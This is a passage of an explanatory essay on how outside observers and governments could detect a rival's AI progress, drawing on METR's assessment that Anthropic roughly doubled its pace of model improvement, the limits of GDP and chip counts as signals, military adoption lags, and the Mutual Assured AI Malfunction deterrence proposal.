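Analysts can also correct an old figure if they know how fast the rival is growing. The correction fails when the pace changes without their noticing. Suppose they have a year-old time horizon and assume it doubles every seven months, when it doubles every three and a half. Their corrected figure is still too low by a factor of 3.3. If they assume an economy grew by 6 percent when it grew by 12, their estimate is only about 6 percent too low. Changes of pace can go unnoticed for years. CIA analysts discovered only in 1982 that Soviet spending on new weapons had been flat since 1975.

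CAISI and others measure in months how far Chinese models are behind American ones, but the same lag is a larger gap in capability when models improve faster. If American models start to improve twice as fast, a Chinese model that stays six months behind will trail by as much progress as used to take a year.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that such a change of pace had probably happened at Anthropic, one of the leading American developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR devoted the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time researchers to the assessment between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount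 and the company's own use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself. But METR learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding covers "well-specified tasks", which a program or another model can grade. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks.

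| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times (95% confidence: 1.5–2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1–2.9 times |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

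METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It also found that AI still cannot make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

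The two ends of the range from 1.3 to 3 lead to very different growth within a year. If an ability used to double every seven months, it would grow about 5-fold in a year at 1.3 times the old pace and about 35-fold at 3 times the old pace.

### What Anthropic withheld

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it thought the information could speed up other developers. Readers cannot see several key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in training methods, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are also missing. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

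Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR disclosed that one member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized the redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable.

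Anthropic had described a smaller speed-up from AI in public than in private. Its public risk report, published in August, acknowledged a significant speed-up of less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. A reader of the public report could reasonably have guessed 1.5.

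Even a friendly legislature has not seen the full assessment. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for it in November. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, but broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

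### What a foreign intelligence service could learn

A foreign intelligence service would have less access than METR unless it had spies or hackers inside the company. Stealing the withheld evidence would help but would not settle the question. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain.

Without such access, a service might compare released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could have concluded that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. Adding the scores of unreleased models makes the acceleration clear. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it. If an ability doubles every three and a half months, a six-week delay hides growth of about a third.

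Counting chips would not have revealed the change either, since compute was not growing faster than before. Counting researchers would be even less useful, because it would miss the work AI adds to theirs. Cotra's calculation shows how large that addition may be. Suppose that training compute and better methods used to contribute one unit each to progress. If progress doubles from two units to four while compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so researchers must be finding them three times as fast. Testing ideas takes both labour and compute. If the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, tripling it with the same compute takes nine times as much labour.

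Cotra allows for uncertainty in these assumptions and gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises her guess to about ten because researchers have already used up some of the easier ideas. An outsider would see the same number of employees. She inferred her figure from METR's estimate, so it is not separate evidence for that estimate. Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but in May METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

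### Why a rival's AI may be easier to follow than its missiles

Outside observers of AI have some advantages that the CIA lacked when it studied Soviet missiles. Large data centres are visible from space, and companies advertise their models to attract customers and investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and American securities law required it to describe its business and its risks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly argued in September that AI's growing ability to build new AI was driving progress. Anyone who believed him would have been roughly right two months before METR reported. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration.

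A company's claims about its progress are weak evidence on their own because it can exaggerate, as Khrushchev did about missile production. Revenue is harder to exaggerate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But he also finds that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster even if neither company's growth rate increases. Revenue is also a poor way to compare countries, because a Chinese developer that gives away its model's parameters may earn little from a very good model.

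Staff also change jobs and take what they know with them. Anthropic's reason for the redactions implies that such knowledge would be valuable to a competitor. This probably helps Beijing more than Washington. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) calls security at Western laboratories "shockingly lax" and says Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate, though Chinese developers partly offset this by publishing their models.

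AI can also make the analysts faster, as it did for METR. It can search satellite images, read company filings in other languages and check one source against another. That shortens the time between gathering evidence and finishing an estimate, but it does not supply evidence that a company keeps secret. It may not speed up the meetings where agencies argue over a joint estimate.

These advantages probably let a foreign intelligence service know which companies are leading and roughly how good their released models are. They are less likely to reveal that the pace of AI progress has doubled within the first few months after it happens.

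### Why GDP may register AI late

A government that cannot see a rival's AI directly might wait for its effects to appear in the rival's economy, but they may take a while. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 on a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. An analyst who measured coding activity would have concluded that the software industry had nearly tripled its output, when users were getting little more than before.

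Programmers also have to decide what to build, and to review and test the code. Suppose writing code is a third of the work of releasing a program, and AI lets programmers write it 2.8 times as fast. The total work falls by about a fifth, so the same people can release 27 percent more programs. Even if writing code took no time, they could release only 50 percent more. The gains would be larger if AI also took over the reviewing and testing.

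The same problem affects estimates of AI research. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, but calculates that it implies each researcher is working more than twice as fast, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

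GDP may also miss gains that have already happened. Statisticians usually value a company's in-house research at cost. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive on the same salaries, the recorded value of their work barely changes until the company sells something that depends on it. Statisticians value most government services at cost too, so an army or spy agency that AI makes more effective on the same budget adds no more to GDP.

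Fast growth from a small base is also hard to see at first. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percent to a country's output one year, and its contribution grows eightfold each year. In the second year it adds 0.8 percent, less than the gap between competing estimates of China's growth in 2025. In the third year it adds 6.4 percent, which would be obvious. These numbers are illustrative, and the bottlenecks that held back software releases would probably slow such growth. But a government that waited for GDP to confirm a rival's lead in AI could learn of it years after the rival's developers did.

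### Why armies absorb AI slowly

The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that a lead of three to six months in AI models means almost nothing militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb the technology. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the site that the Pentagon's main obstacle is the gap between a prototype and a system that commanders trust. To close that gap, a military needs clean data, secure computers, and clear rules on who may act on a machine's advice.

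It also needs AI that works on a battlefield. Most military AI systems need an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. Under OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, troops can reach its models only through the cloud, so engineers cannot build the models into a weapon or a sensor. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project to develop AI that works when communications fail, but the project is at an early stage.

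If adoption takes this long, a small lead in models matters less than how quickly each army can adopt them. Suppose one country's models are six months ahead, but its forces take four years to put a model to use and its rival's take two and a half. The rival then fields AI of the same quality a year earlier. Analysts can follow some of this adoption in the traditional way, by watching exercises, contracts and budgets, and it is slow enough for their estimates to keep up.

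Cyberattacks are probably the main exception. An intelligence agency that has a model good at finding software flaws can use it without building a new weapon or retraining an army. Hacking is also where the British and American testers found Kimi K3 well behind the newest American models, so a lead of a few months could matter in cyberattacks even if it makes little difference to tanks and ships.

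### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects

Some strategists worry more about one state suddenly pulling far ahead than about gradual adoption. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to prevent this. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of Mutual Assured Destruction.

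*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that major powers will watch one another's progress towards superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. A state that saw a rival trying to gain sole control of it would disable the rival's projects with cyberattacks or, if necessary, missile strikes. If every state expects this response, none has much reason to try. The paper suggests that this situation would arise by itself, but that states should make it safer by communicating with one another and building data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.

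The idea follows the logic of preventive war, but sabotage should harm the state less than a war would, so the state may be willing to act on weaker evidence. Suppose it values avoiding the rival's dominance at 100 and expects to lose 10 from sabotage, including the rival's retaliation. If sabotage always worked, the state would gain by acting whenever it thought the rival had more than a 10 percent chance of becoming dominant. If it acted when the chance was just over 10 percent, then about nine times in ten it would be attacking a project that would not have led to dominance.

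AI Frontiers objects that states cannot observe one another well enough for this to be stable. The United States might mistake China's stockpiling of chips for a national cloud service for a bid for superintelligence. It might also overlook a new training method that needs few chips, as many American officials overlooked DeepSeek. Progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to report, and may be spread across a dozen or more laboratories. Each side would also have a reason to make its programme look weaker than it is, the reverse of what Khrushchev did. Spying meant to reassure a government could also help it catch up, so the other side might treat it as theft.

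METR's finding strengthens this objection, because a government that watched chips and data centres would have missed the acceleration at Anthropic.

People who can see the evidence also find it hard to agree on when a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy sets one for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thought it already had. In an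 amended filing on 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. A company and its invited evaluators thus disagreed by weeks or months about when the company had met its own criteria, and rival governments would have to agree with far less information.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognized part of the problem. They called for ways to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use" and hoped AI would eventually help verify what rivals were doing. But according to AI Frontiers, these tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

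Defenders of the proposal can also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line, because a state that does not know exactly what would provoke sabotage has a reason to be cautious. This argument is more convincing for a secret government project than for ordinary commercial competition. Anthropic's rate of progress seems to have doubled because its staff used AI to do their jobs, and its competitors are using AI the same way. If this is enough to provoke sabotage, every leading developer is a target, and no state can avoid provoking it without holding back its whole industry.

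States could instead agree to make the line visible. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can pass in and out of small groups of chips, for example groups of 128. The chips could still answer users' questions, but they could not share data fast enough to join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the buildings but not to the developers' code. The limit would do less to slow AI research that relies on models writing code and analysing results, because that work uses chips in much the same way as answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that future agreements may have to cover this use as well as training.

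Inspectors might also interview staff and examine internal data in both countries, as METR did at Anthropic. That would address the question that governments cannot answer with satellites and chip counts, but companies would have to show rival governments the kind of evidence that Anthropic has so far refused to show a British parliamentary committee.
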